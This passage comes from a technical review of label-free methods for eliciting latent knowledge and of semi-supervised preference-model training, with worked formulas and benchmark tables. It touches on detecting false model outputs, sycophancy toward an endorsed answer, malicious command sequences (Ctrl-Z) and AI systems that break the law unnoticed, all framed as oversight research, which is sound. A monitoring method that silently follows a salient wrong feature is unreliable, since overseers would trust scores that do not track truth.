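In the poem task, nothing pointed the model towards the wanted feature. A competing feature can also pull the model away from a concept it does represent. Researchers first showed this with CCS, a method that *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed for finding what a model knows even when its output is false.

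CCS makes two copies of a yes-or-no question, adds "Yes" to one and "No" to the other, and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" copies, and likewise for "No", so that the added word no longer separates the two groups. A linear probe then turns the activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each copy is true. Training minimises the average of

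$$L=\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises contradiction and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and a confident, consistent answer of 1 and 0 gives zero.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was good evidence that CCS could find information the model's answers did not reflect.

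These scores depend on someone knowing which end of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could identify that end without labels, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so joining statements at random produces more falsehoods. Swapping "true" and "false" would break this rule. A reversed ranking is still a valid ranking, so the same method doesn't work for a preference model that outputs only scores.

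### Alice's opinion

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency requirements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Let $h$ be 1 if a question contains the letter z and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ gets a loss of

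$$[h-h]^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2=0,$$

which is as good as the loss of a perfect truth probe. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, with 50 random starting points for each method.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to classify each review as positive or negative. With the extra words, their accuracy on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

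In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned T5 model showed this pattern as clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs but only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, although accuracy suffers equally in either case.

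A probe can learn Alice's opinion even when the text doesn't state it. In a third experiment, example answers showed Alice classifying texts correctly except those about companies, which she misclassified on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers as Alice on new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, mostly gave the correct answers.

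PCA finds the direction in which activations vary most, without using logical consistency. Across the experiments, it still agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that what CCS finds depends mostly on how prominent a feature is in the activations, and little on the consistency rule.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as ICM's answer to this problem. It should exclude labels that split the questions arbitrarily, because no model could guess such labels from one another. It is less likely to exclude labels that agree with Alice, since that rule is easy to infer from a few examples.

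### More realistic distractions

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They compared CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting, including the bootstrapped prompting that had performed about as well as ICM. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains on labelled examples of an easy task and relies on the training carrying over to a harder one. Their easy task was to judge whether statements that one number is larger than another are true.

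One group of tests paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. A distracting feature was added to one of the two, chosen at random, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether response 1 was "more correct" than response 2. In the sycophancy version, the prompt included a remark that a professor had given that solution's answer. Other tests used existing data with two competing labels, drawn from LIAR (political statements from a fact-checking website) and Civil Comments (comments from news sites).

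| Wanted judgement | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct GSM8K solution | A professor's endorsement | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points |
| Correct GSM8K solution | Extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Correct GSM8K solution | Past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| Factual correctness (LIAR) | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes matched leaning more closely |
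| Sexual explicitness (Civil Comments) | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as closely, or more closely |

To interpret the sycophancy result, suppose a method is 80% accurate without the professor. If it follows the professor in a share $s$ of pairs, where it is right half the time, and otherwise performs as before, its accuracy is $0.8-0.3s$. A drop of 10 points then means it follows the professor in a third of all pairs. Following the professor is usually reasonable, because professors are usually right about school mathematics. Here their endorsements were random, and a method could learn that only by checking them against independent evidence about which solutions were correct.

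The model failed on LIAR even though the prompt explicitly asked whether each statement was factually correct. Part of the reason may be that a small model answering without step-by-step reasoning can't tell whether many political claims are true. Lack of knowledge should matter less on Civil Comments, where the model can judge explicitness from the comment itself. Bootstrapped prompting did better there, so the wording of a prompt can sometimes outweigh a competing feature.

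These are problems for preference models too. A model trained without labels to compare medical answers could learn to favour the answer that agrees with the patient's theory, even if it is prompted to pick the more accurate one.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, observed that subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages removes only the most salient feature, and that the next most salient one may not be knowledge. Their method, which uses no labels, groups similar activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average separately. Canavan and colleagues found that it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the sycophancy data.

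The other remedy combines 128 or 256 probes in the hope that at least one tracks the truth, reversing any probe that disagrees with the current majority on more than half of the examples. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided learning political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Agreement between probes shows that they share a feature, but it may be the wrong one.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

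Developers often want to detect something rare, such as malicious code, and without labels they cannot collect equal numbers of good and bad examples. This imbalance should be a problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" copy is false and every "No" copy is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the information about truth along with the added word.

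When the GSM8K training set contained only incorrect solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. Both did much worse when it contained only correct solutions.

Another test of the methods used Ctrl-Z, a collection of computer command sequences, some of which download and run malware. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores better than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing yields 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalization, which does not use those examples, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

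Scores were already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the low scores to salient features such as length. A method could also gain some accuracy from an accidental clue, the style of a weaker model that wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and no commands in the malicious ones.

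Including each pair in both orders keeps comparisons balanced, but imbalance is a problem again when developers need an absolute standard, such as whether an answer is safe enough to send.

Another test concerned questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. They measured this with

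$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the scores on GSM8K and on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If the averages are equal, mathematics scores of ±2 and political scores of ±0.5 give 94%. If the political scores are also ±2, the result is 50%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the political and mathematical scores had equal averages, 60% would mean that the political scores spread 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. CCS mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

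For a preference model, the closest equivalent is a pair on which experts split evenly, where the two scores should be nearly equal. Training on many expert votes pushes these scores together, but the CCS loss pushes them apart because, among consistent answers, it is highest at a probability of 50%. A label-free model trained with this loss may therefore look most decisive on these pairs, and pairwise accuracy would not show the problem.

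### Scores that assume a known direction

The low scores for CCS and PCA are still somewhat generous, because Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose each probe's direction. An AUROC of 0.75 would be 0.25 with the probe reversed. They did not do this for easy-to-hard probes, whose labelled examples already set the direction, so the comparison favours the unsupervised probes.

The same choice affects the 53% accuracy of CCS on Alpaca, the only direct test of the method on preferences between assistant responses. With 933 test comparisons, a probe with no information about the preferences would score 53% or better in one of its two directions about 7% of the time at any given layer. Wen and colleagues also picked the best of the model's layers, which makes such a score more likely still, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

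### Labels from easier tasks

If experts can't judge the hard cases, they may still be able to label easy ones. Canavan and colleagues combined the two sources of information in two ways. One probe minimised a weighted sum of the CCS loss on unlabelled hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on labelled easy ones. The other method built many probes without labels and used the easy examples to decide how much to trust each of them, with weights proportional to

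$$e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}.$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. The unlabelled data was meant to supply the candidate concepts, and the easy labels were meant to exclude the wrong ones. The combinations sometimes did better than either source alone, but not reliably.

The likely reason is that a label excludes a competing rule only if the rule gives the wrong answer on that example. Let $\delta$ be the share of labelled examples on which the competing rule differs from the truth. The chance that $n$ independent labels all fail to exclude it is $(1-\delta)^n$. On GSM8K pairs with a random professor, $\delta$ is one half, so the chance is 0.1% after ten labels. If the rule differs from the truth on only 1% of easy examples, the chance is still 37% after 100 labels. Statements about the size of numbers contain no professors, so $\delta$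 is zero and no number of labels can exclude the rule "agree with the professor".

Common human beliefs are especially hard to separate from the truth. People are usually right about easy questions, so labels on those questions fit both "true" and "what most people think". The two differ mainly on hard questions. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple label-free techniques may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. In the medical example, a developer might collect labels on answers with obvious dosage errors, which doctors and patients would judge alike. Those labels would be little help in cases where patients prefer a reassuring answer and doctors prefer an urgent warning.

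Easy labels can still help. They determine a probe's direction, and labels about number sizes gave the best result on mostly safe Ctrl-Z data with the larger Llama. Canavan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on easy tasks improved performance on harder ones. How well this transfers probably depends on how much the tasks differ. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post wrote that training on easy data works less well in practice when the shift is large.

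Choosing easy labels is most defensible when nobody can judge the hard cases. For many preference models, specialists can judge the difficult comparisons but are expensive. A small budget would then do more to exclude competing rules if it were spent on comparisons like those the model will face.

### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues worry most that label-free methods could fail silently. Developers have the strongest reason to use these methods when they have no correct labels for the task, but without labels they can't measure accuracy. Good results on GSM8K or a standard preference benchmark offer limited reassurance if the real data have a more salient competing feature. Their example is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.

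The training loss can't be used to detect that a probe has learned the wrong feature, since a perfect "Banana" probe has the same CCS loss as a perfect truth probe. Disagreement between training runs is a better signal. In the experiment about companies, probes that differed only in their random starting points gave opposite answers, which a developer could have seen without labels. But when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the CCS runs no longer split into two groups, so comparing runs is least useful when the competing feature is strongest.

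Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding distracting features on purpose and checking whether a method follows them. This test takes little effort because the developer knows where the distraction is. It can reveal sensitivity to punctuation or the mention of a professor, but not to a feature that nobody thought to add.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these experiments involve judging whether single statements are true, and only the altered GSM8K pairs and the poems closely resemble preference data. Farquhar and colleagues used models from 2022 or earlier, and Canavan and colleagues relied mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The jump from 0.67 to 0.87 on Ctrl-Z is a hint that larger models may be harder to distract, but that comparison involves only one method.

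Canavan and colleagues also studied only prompts and linear probes. They did not run ICM or fine-tune models on generated labels, which is how Wen and colleagues obtained their best results. Fine-tuning on labels that follow a professor would probably teach the model to follow professors, but a consistency rule or a larger model might produce better labels.

These experiments also did not increase the amount of unlabelled data while a distracting feature was present, so they don't measure a plateau. They do show that label-free methods can settle on the wrong feature. The reason to expect that more data would not help is the mathematical argument, which is strongest when the competing feature is unrelated to the truth, as the sun, the fruit and the professor were.

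## Training on a small labelled set and many pseudo-labels

A few labels can rule out a wrong feature, such as a professor's endorsement, but a preference model usually needs thousands of comparisons to learn a standard in detail. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $10 to $30. At those prices, 600 comparisons cost $6,000 to $18,000, and 60,000 cost up to $1.8 million. Semi-supervised methods try to use only the smaller number of expert labels. The model trains on the labelled comparisons, labels a much larger pool itself, and then trains on both.

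### What a few labels can correct

Suppose again that the model prefers padded answers to better short ones, and consider all the training labels on such pairs. Let experts supply a share $w$ of the total weight, always favouring the short answer, and let the rest be pseudo-labels that always favour the padded one. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(r_{\text{short}}-r_{\text{padded}})=w,$$

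so the model learns to prefer the short answer only if $w$ is above one half. If 600 expert labels and 20,000 pseudo-labels cover the same mix of comparisons and count equally, $w$ is about 0.03. Each expert label would have to count for more than 33 pseudo-labels to change the outcome.

Expert labels therefore help most in the first round of training, before any pseudo-labels exist. If that round includes enough padded pairs, the model stops preferring padding and labels such pairs correctly. The pseudo-labelled pairs can then correct scattered mistakes, because a model trained on only 600 comparisons misjudges many pairs that resemble ones it gets right. A systematic error that remains after the first round will probably persist, as it does in self-training with no labelled set.

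### Keeping the comparisons the model is sure of

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of pseudo-labelling on language models. Its method, SSRM, mostly uses reward models that take both responses as input and output the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each one separately. The method has five steps.

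1. Fine-tune a language model on the labelled comparisons.
2. Have it pick the better response in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs in which its confidence is at least 0.8.
4. Go back to the original language model and fine-tune it on the labelled comparisons together with the pairs from step 3.
5. Repeat from step 2, for three rounds in all.

The table shows average RewardBench accuracy in per cent. Gemma-2B started with labels for a quarter of the data (175,000 comparisons), and Llama-3-8B with labels for a sixteenth (43,750). PairRM, a small reward model already trained on other preference data, got no new labels.

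| Model | Untrained | Labels only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All data labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 48.3 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.0 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | 58.0 | – | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

Pseudo-labels closed 76% of the gap between partial and full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. Gemma gained only 0.3 points in the last round and finished 3.2 points short of full supervision. Its gains seem to have levelled off over the rounds, and the remaining gap shows that the missing labels still had value. All three rounds used the same fixed pool, so it is unclear whether fresh pairs would have closed the gap.

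A separate Llama model, trained on a quarter of the labels with no pseudo-labels, scored 83.7%, so pseudo-labels improved Llama about as much as another 131,000 real labels did. He et al. chose the smaller starting set for Llama because they expected little further improvement if they started with a quarter of the labels. That choice makes the gain look large, since starting with a quarter would have left at most 2.5 points to gain. Each round also made one pass over a growing data set, so the later models trained for more steps than the one with labels only, which could explain some of the improvement.

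The confidence filter seems to have worked because Gemma was underconfident after the first step. Its choices were right more often than its probabilities implied, unlike those of a model that is 95% sure of its padded answers. The filter was also strict, and by the third round it had admitted 308,000 pairs for Llama, fewer than half of the unlabelled pool.

The labels were of mixed quality. He and colleagues combined eight public data sets, including HH-RLHF, which records crowd workers' choices, SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback, which uses ratings by GPT-4. Training on all these labels isn't the same as training on expert labels, and the difference shows in one part of RewardBench. On difficult chat comparisons, Gemma's score fell from 50% to 36% after training on a quarter of the labels, and reached only 37.5% with all of them. He and colleagues explain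 that longer answers tend to win in the easy chat comparisons and simpler ones in the difficult set, and that a small model struggles to learn both. Pseudo-labels repeated the standard set by the original labels, including the part that was wrong for the difficult comparisons, and Gemma's score stayed at 36%.

A higher average accuracy can also hide a decline in one category. Over three rounds, PairRM's safety accuracy rose from 40% to 89%, while its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 53% to 43%.

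He and colleagues warn that a model with too few initial labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and then learn from them. This may have happened when Lee and colleagues reran SSRM with 611 labelled pairs, about a seventieth as many as Llama had in the original experiment. They trained assistants with the resulting reward models and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The Mistral-7B assistant scored 5.4, against 7.5 or 7.6 for methods that used only the labels. With Llama-3-8B, SSRM scored 6.2 and the labels-only methods scored about 8. Using ten times as many labels barely changed either result.

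Those losses seem too large for wrong pseudo-labels alone to explain. Lee and colleagues also had the assistants write new responses for SSRM to compare, and they were testing a rival to their own method. On AlpacaEval 2, the same Llama assistant with 611 labels had a length-controlled win rate of 14.9%, slightly above the 14.4% of the best labels-only method. The rerun gives reason to doubt that SSRM works with a few hundred labels, but it doesn't show why SSRM failed.

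### Sorting single responses with a threshold

SSRM needs two responses to every unlabelled prompt, but developers more often have collections of questions with one answer each, which they gathered for ordinary fine-tuning. Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), which Lee and colleagues propose, sorts such answers into good and bad.

SSPO trains the assistant directly, without a separate reward model. It scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

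$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives to the response, $|y|$ is its length in tokens and $\beta$ is a constant. The score comes from SimPO, an earlier method that trains an assistant on labelled pairs by raising this number for the winner relative to the loser.

The labelled pairs also supply two sets of scores, one for winning responses and one for losing ones. SSPO estimates a smooth density for each set, $p_w$ and $p_l$, by placing a small bell curve on every score and adding the curves up. It then chooses the threshold $\delta$ that minimises

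$$R(\delta)=P(\text{win})\int_{-\infty}^{\delta}p_w(r)\,dr+P(\text{lose})\int_{\delta}^{\infty}p_l(r)\,dr,$$

the chance of putting a response on the wrong side. An unlabelled response above $\delta$ becomes a good example and one below it a bad example. If losing scores follow a bell curve around 1, winning scores follow one around 4, both have a standard deviation of 1 and both are equally common, the best threshold is 2.5 and 7% of responses land on the wrong side. If the winning scores centre on 2 instead, the best threshold is 1.5 and the error is 31%.

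Because the scores change during training, SSPO recalculates the threshold on every batch and smooths it with a running average. It also shifts weight gradually from labelled to unlabelled data. At step $\tau$, the labelled loss has weight

$$\gamma=\max\left\{\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\ e^{-\lambda\tau}\right\},$$

and the pseudo-labelled loss has weight $1-\gamma$, where $n_L$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of labelled pairs and unlabelled responses. With a decay rate $\lambda$ of 0.001, the two are equal after 693 steps. With 611 pairs and 20,786 responses, the labelled weight can fall as low as 2.9%. The schedule matters less than one might expect. With Mistral-7B and 611 pairs, a constant weight of one half gave a win rate of 26.0%, compared with 26.7% for the schedule.

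Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold exists if the winning and losing scores are far enough apart. They assume that both sets are independent draws from distributions whose tails shrink at least as fast as a bell curve's, with means $\mu_w>\mu_l$ and spreads $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_l$. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ satisfy

$$n_L\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right)\le\alpha .$$

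If $\mu_l+t_1=\mu_w-t_2$, that point separates every losing labelled response from every winning one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The exponential terms bound the probability that a single score is that far from its mean, and the factor $n_L$ extends the bound to all the pairs.

This is a very strong assumption. With equal spreads and 95% probability, the two means must be nine standard deviations apart for 611 pairs and ten for 6,113 pairs. A model with scores that far apart would order practically every pair correctly, so it would have almost nothing to learn from pseudo-labels. Lee and colleagues call the theorem a conceptual foundation, and their plots show the two distributions overlapping heavily early in training. In practice, SSPO uses the threshold that makes the fewest errors, which doesn't require clean separation.

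### How much the sorting adds

The main experiment took its labels from UltraFeedback and its unlabelled responses from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote. The table gives Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on all the UltraChat responses, as though every one were good.

| Training | 611 labelled pairs | 6,113 labelled pairs |
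|---|---|---|
| SimPO, labels only | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| DPO, labels only | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SimPO and imitation | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO and imitation | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

With 611 labels, SSPO did better than labels-only methods with ten times as many, but so did imitation, without any threshold or pseudo-labels. The closest comparison is SimPO with imitation, because SSPO uses SimPO's loss on the labelled pairs. Sorting the responses added 1.6 and 2.7 points to that baseline, but SSPO beat DPO with imitation by only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Most of the benefit came from training on 20,786 competent answers, so the results are weak evidence that pseudo-labels teach a model to tell good answers from bad ones.

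Results with other models were weaker. With 611 labels, Llama-3-8B reached a win rate of about 15%, roughly level with SSRM and less than a point above the best labels-only method. With 6,113 labels it reached 20.7%, four points above the best labels-only method. In a medical version, which started from a Mistral-based medical model and 1,093 labelled comparisons, no method beat plain DPO's 8.7%. The additional medical text did not measurably help there, although AlpacaEval consists mostly of general questions and may not have detected an improvement in medical answers.

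GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, judged the win rates. The experiment therefore measures how few GPT-4 labels it takes to train an assistant whose answers GPT-4 Turbo prefers, but it doesn't measure agreement with human experts.

### The offset that comparisons leave free

A single threshold only makes sense if a score means the same thing for every prompt, and training on comparisons doesn't ensure this. Take any reward model and add a number $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$, with a different number for each prompt if you like. The predicted preference is

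$$\sigma\bigl([r_A+c(x)]-[r_B+c(x)]\bigr)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

which is what it was before. The Bradley–Terry loss is also unchanged, so no quantity of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine $c(x)$.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with two prompts. The preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on the other. The preferred response scores higher on both prompts, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a threshold of 50 would label the rejected response to the first prompt good and the preferred response to the second bad. Even the best threshold gets one of the four responses wrong. If each pair's scores had a mean of zero, they would be 0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts, and a threshold of zero would label all four responses correctly.

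The cost of unequal offsets has a simple upper limit. Write the two scores in a pair as $m+d/2$ and $m-d/2$, and compare the preferred response from one pair with the rejected response from another, whose mean and difference are $m'$ and $d'$. The gap between them is

$$\frac{d+d'}{2}+(m-m').$$

Exchanging the two pairs reverses the sign of $m-m'$ and leaves the other term alone, so on average the first-order effect of the offsets cancels. The curvature of the logistic loss is never more than one quarter, which limits the rest. Xu and colleagues obtain

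$$L_{\text{cross}}\le L_{\text{BT}}+\tfrac14\operatorname{Var}(m),$$

where $L_{\text{cross}}$ is the average loss when the two responses come from separately drawn pairs. In the example with two prompts, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the cross-prompt loss is about 24.9. After centring, both are 0.31.

SSRM doesn't have this problem because it always compares two responses to the same prompt. SSPO may have a version of it, because its score is an average log-probability, and a correct recitation of the alphabet is far more predictable than a good original poem. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with SSPO, so it's unclear how much this matters in practice.

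### Calibrating pseudo-labels for each user

Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, trains reward models for individual people. Labels are especially scarce in this setting because each person can compare only so many responses. PerSPL uses one shared pool of single responses, and the same response can be labelled "good" for one user and "bad" for another.

Training begins with the labelled comparisons alone. Besides the Bradley–Terry loss, it includes a small penalty on

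$$\left(\frac{r^++r^-}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pushes the mean of each labelled pair towards zero. Subtracting the mean afterwards wouldn't work for the pool, where a response has no partner, so the model has to learn to produce centred scores.

PerSPL then converts scores into probabilities separately for each user. It marks each preferred response in that user's comparisons with a 1 and each rejected one with a 0, then fits the closest curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose a user's three comparisons contain rejected responses with scores of −2, −1 and 0.5, and preferred ones with scores of 0, 1 and 2. The marks fall only between the scores 0 and 0.5, so the fit averages those two marks, giving probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 in order of score. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, PerSPL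 uses an unlabelled response that scores 1.5 as a good example for this user, uses one that scores −1.5 as a bad example, and discards one that scores 0.2.

The model then starts over and trains on both kinds of label, with most of the weight on the real ones. PerSPL refits the curves to the labelled comparisons after each pass through the training data, and relabels the pool at the end of each round.

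The labels determine which direction counts as better for each user, where the threshold lies and how confident the model should be. But the model has already trained on the comparisons used to set its confidence, so it will look more accurate on them than it is on new ones. Held-out labels would be a better check. If a model is 95% confident on each of 50 held-out comparisons and gets 40 or fewer right, its confidence is almost certainly too high, since a model that was right 95% of the time would score that low less than once in 5,000 times.

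In this method, "good" also means only that a response won its comparison. The curve estimates how likely a response with a given score is to have won. If both answers to a prompt are excellent, the weaker one still counts as a bad example.

### Results for real and simulated users

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on 38 active visitors to Chatbot Arena. In each of five runs, they treated half as "seen" users, with 25 labelled comparisons each, and half as "unseen" users, with 12 each. They made the unlabelled pool from another 3,166 comparisons by removing the labels and the users' identities. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. LoRe is an earlier method that represents each user's taste as a mixture of a few shared ones.

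| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, same scores for everyone | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| LoRe | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| PerSPL | 83.0 | 81.0 |

All three use a Skywork reward model already trained on a large number of preferences, and that model accounts for most of the accuracy. PerSPL adds only a small layer on top. For unseen users on this benchmark, PerSPL adjusts the balance between two shared scoring rules, which takes a single number per person. This helps explain why 12 labels can be enough.

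PerSPL beat LoRe by 1.7 points for seen users and 2.7 for unseen ones, with 95% intervals of 0.1 to 3.5 and 1.1 to 4.3. These intervals describe variation across five divisions of the same 38 people, and a different group might give different results. The comparison also doesn't show how much the pseudo-labels contributed, because Xu and colleagues did not report a version of PerSPL without them on Chatbot Arena. On their other data, PerSPL beat LoRe even without pseudo-labels. For seen users in one set of simulated preferences, LoRe scored 69.6%, PerSPL without pseudo-labels 70.9% and the full method 71.6%.

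An Arena visitor's vote is a crowd label for most preference models, but here the target is the visitor's own taste, on which the visitor is arguably the expert. The other tests used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and two kinds of simulated user. For HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues simulated users by giving random weights to human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. For PersonalLLM, they mixed the scores of ten existing reward models.

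### When pseudo-labels lower accuracy

The most useful experiment in the paper switches centring and pseudo-labels on and off. The table gives accuracy for seen users, in per cent.

| Data | Labels only | With pseudo-labels, no centring | With pseudo-labels and centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, milder differences between users | 70.9 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| HelpSteer2, sharper differences between users | 65.4 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
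| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per user | 69.5 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per user | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.9 |

Without centring, adding pseudo-labels reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points, even though the real labels kept 70% of the weight. This was probably because the pseudo-labels partly reflected which prompt a response belonged to rather than how good it was. Without pseudo-labels, centring changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so a developer who tested it only on a model trained with real labels would have seen no reason to include it.

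With centring, pseudo-labels improved results by 0.5 to 1.8 points for seen users and by 0 to 0.6 points for unseen users. Only one of the four results for unseen users was clearly above zero. These gains are small for pools of 50,000 to 150,000 responses.

On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues varied the confidence threshold from 0.5, which accepts nearly every pseudo-label, to 0.9, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. So a strict filter isn't always necessary, although He and colleagues had argued that training on all the pseudo-labels would leave a model unchanged. The experiment without centring shows that filtering doesn't correct for scores that mean different things on different prompts.

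Pseudo-labels are also less useful when the unlabelled responses come from models not represented in the labelled set. Xu and colleagues tested this on PersonalLLM after reversing 20% of the labels at random. The labelled responses came from six language models, and part of the unlabelled pool came from two others, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. A preference model trained only on the labelled set was 81.5% accurate.

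| Share of the pool from the two new models | Accuracy (%) | Gain over labels only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7 | 3.21 |
| 25% | 84.6 | 3.07 |
| 50% | 83.6 | 2.14 |
| 75% | 82.7 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 82.2 | 0.66 |

The average gain shrank by about four fifths but stayed positive. It disappeared for unseen users, for whom accuracy was 82.7% with labels alone and 82.5% when the whole pool came from the new models. Developers would face this problem whenever they collect labels on one assistant's answers and then use pseudo-labels on its successor's answers.

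### The same idea in control tasks

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method earlier to train simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The reward model labels further pairs of clips from the robot's experience and trains on those it labels with high confidence. SURF also crops the clips at random, on the assumption that slightly shorter or shifted versions would get the same label.

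A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so they were always correct. In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match training on the true reward, while an earlier method needed about 2,500. Some of that reduction comes from cropping, which helped even without pseudo-labels.

Park and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, much higher than the 0.8 in SSRM. Lowering it to 0.95 gave worse results on a walking task. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 0.95 corresponds to a score gap of 2.9 and 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. In PerSPL, however, the threshold hardly mattered. This difference suggests that developers can't reuse a good value from one task on another, and need labelled data from their own task to choose it.

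*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to cases where a robot can't practise during training. It learns a model of how the environment responds, uses that model to generate new behaviour, and has several reward models label the results in pairs. A pair enters the training set only if the reward models are confident and agree closely. Requiring agreement removes some random errors, but reward models trained on the same few labels may share mistakes.

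### How the gain changes with more labels

Lee and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the correct answer is always known. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest. The training data were 1,000 unlabelled examples and between 10 and 10,000 labelled pairs. The table compares the accuracy of SSPO in its default setting with that of the best method that used only labels.

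| Labelled pairs | Best labels-only method (%) | SSPO (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.2 | 84.1 | +7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 87.9 | +10.2 |
| 100 | 84.6 | 96.0 | +11.4 |
| 1,000 | 98.6 | 98.3 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0 |

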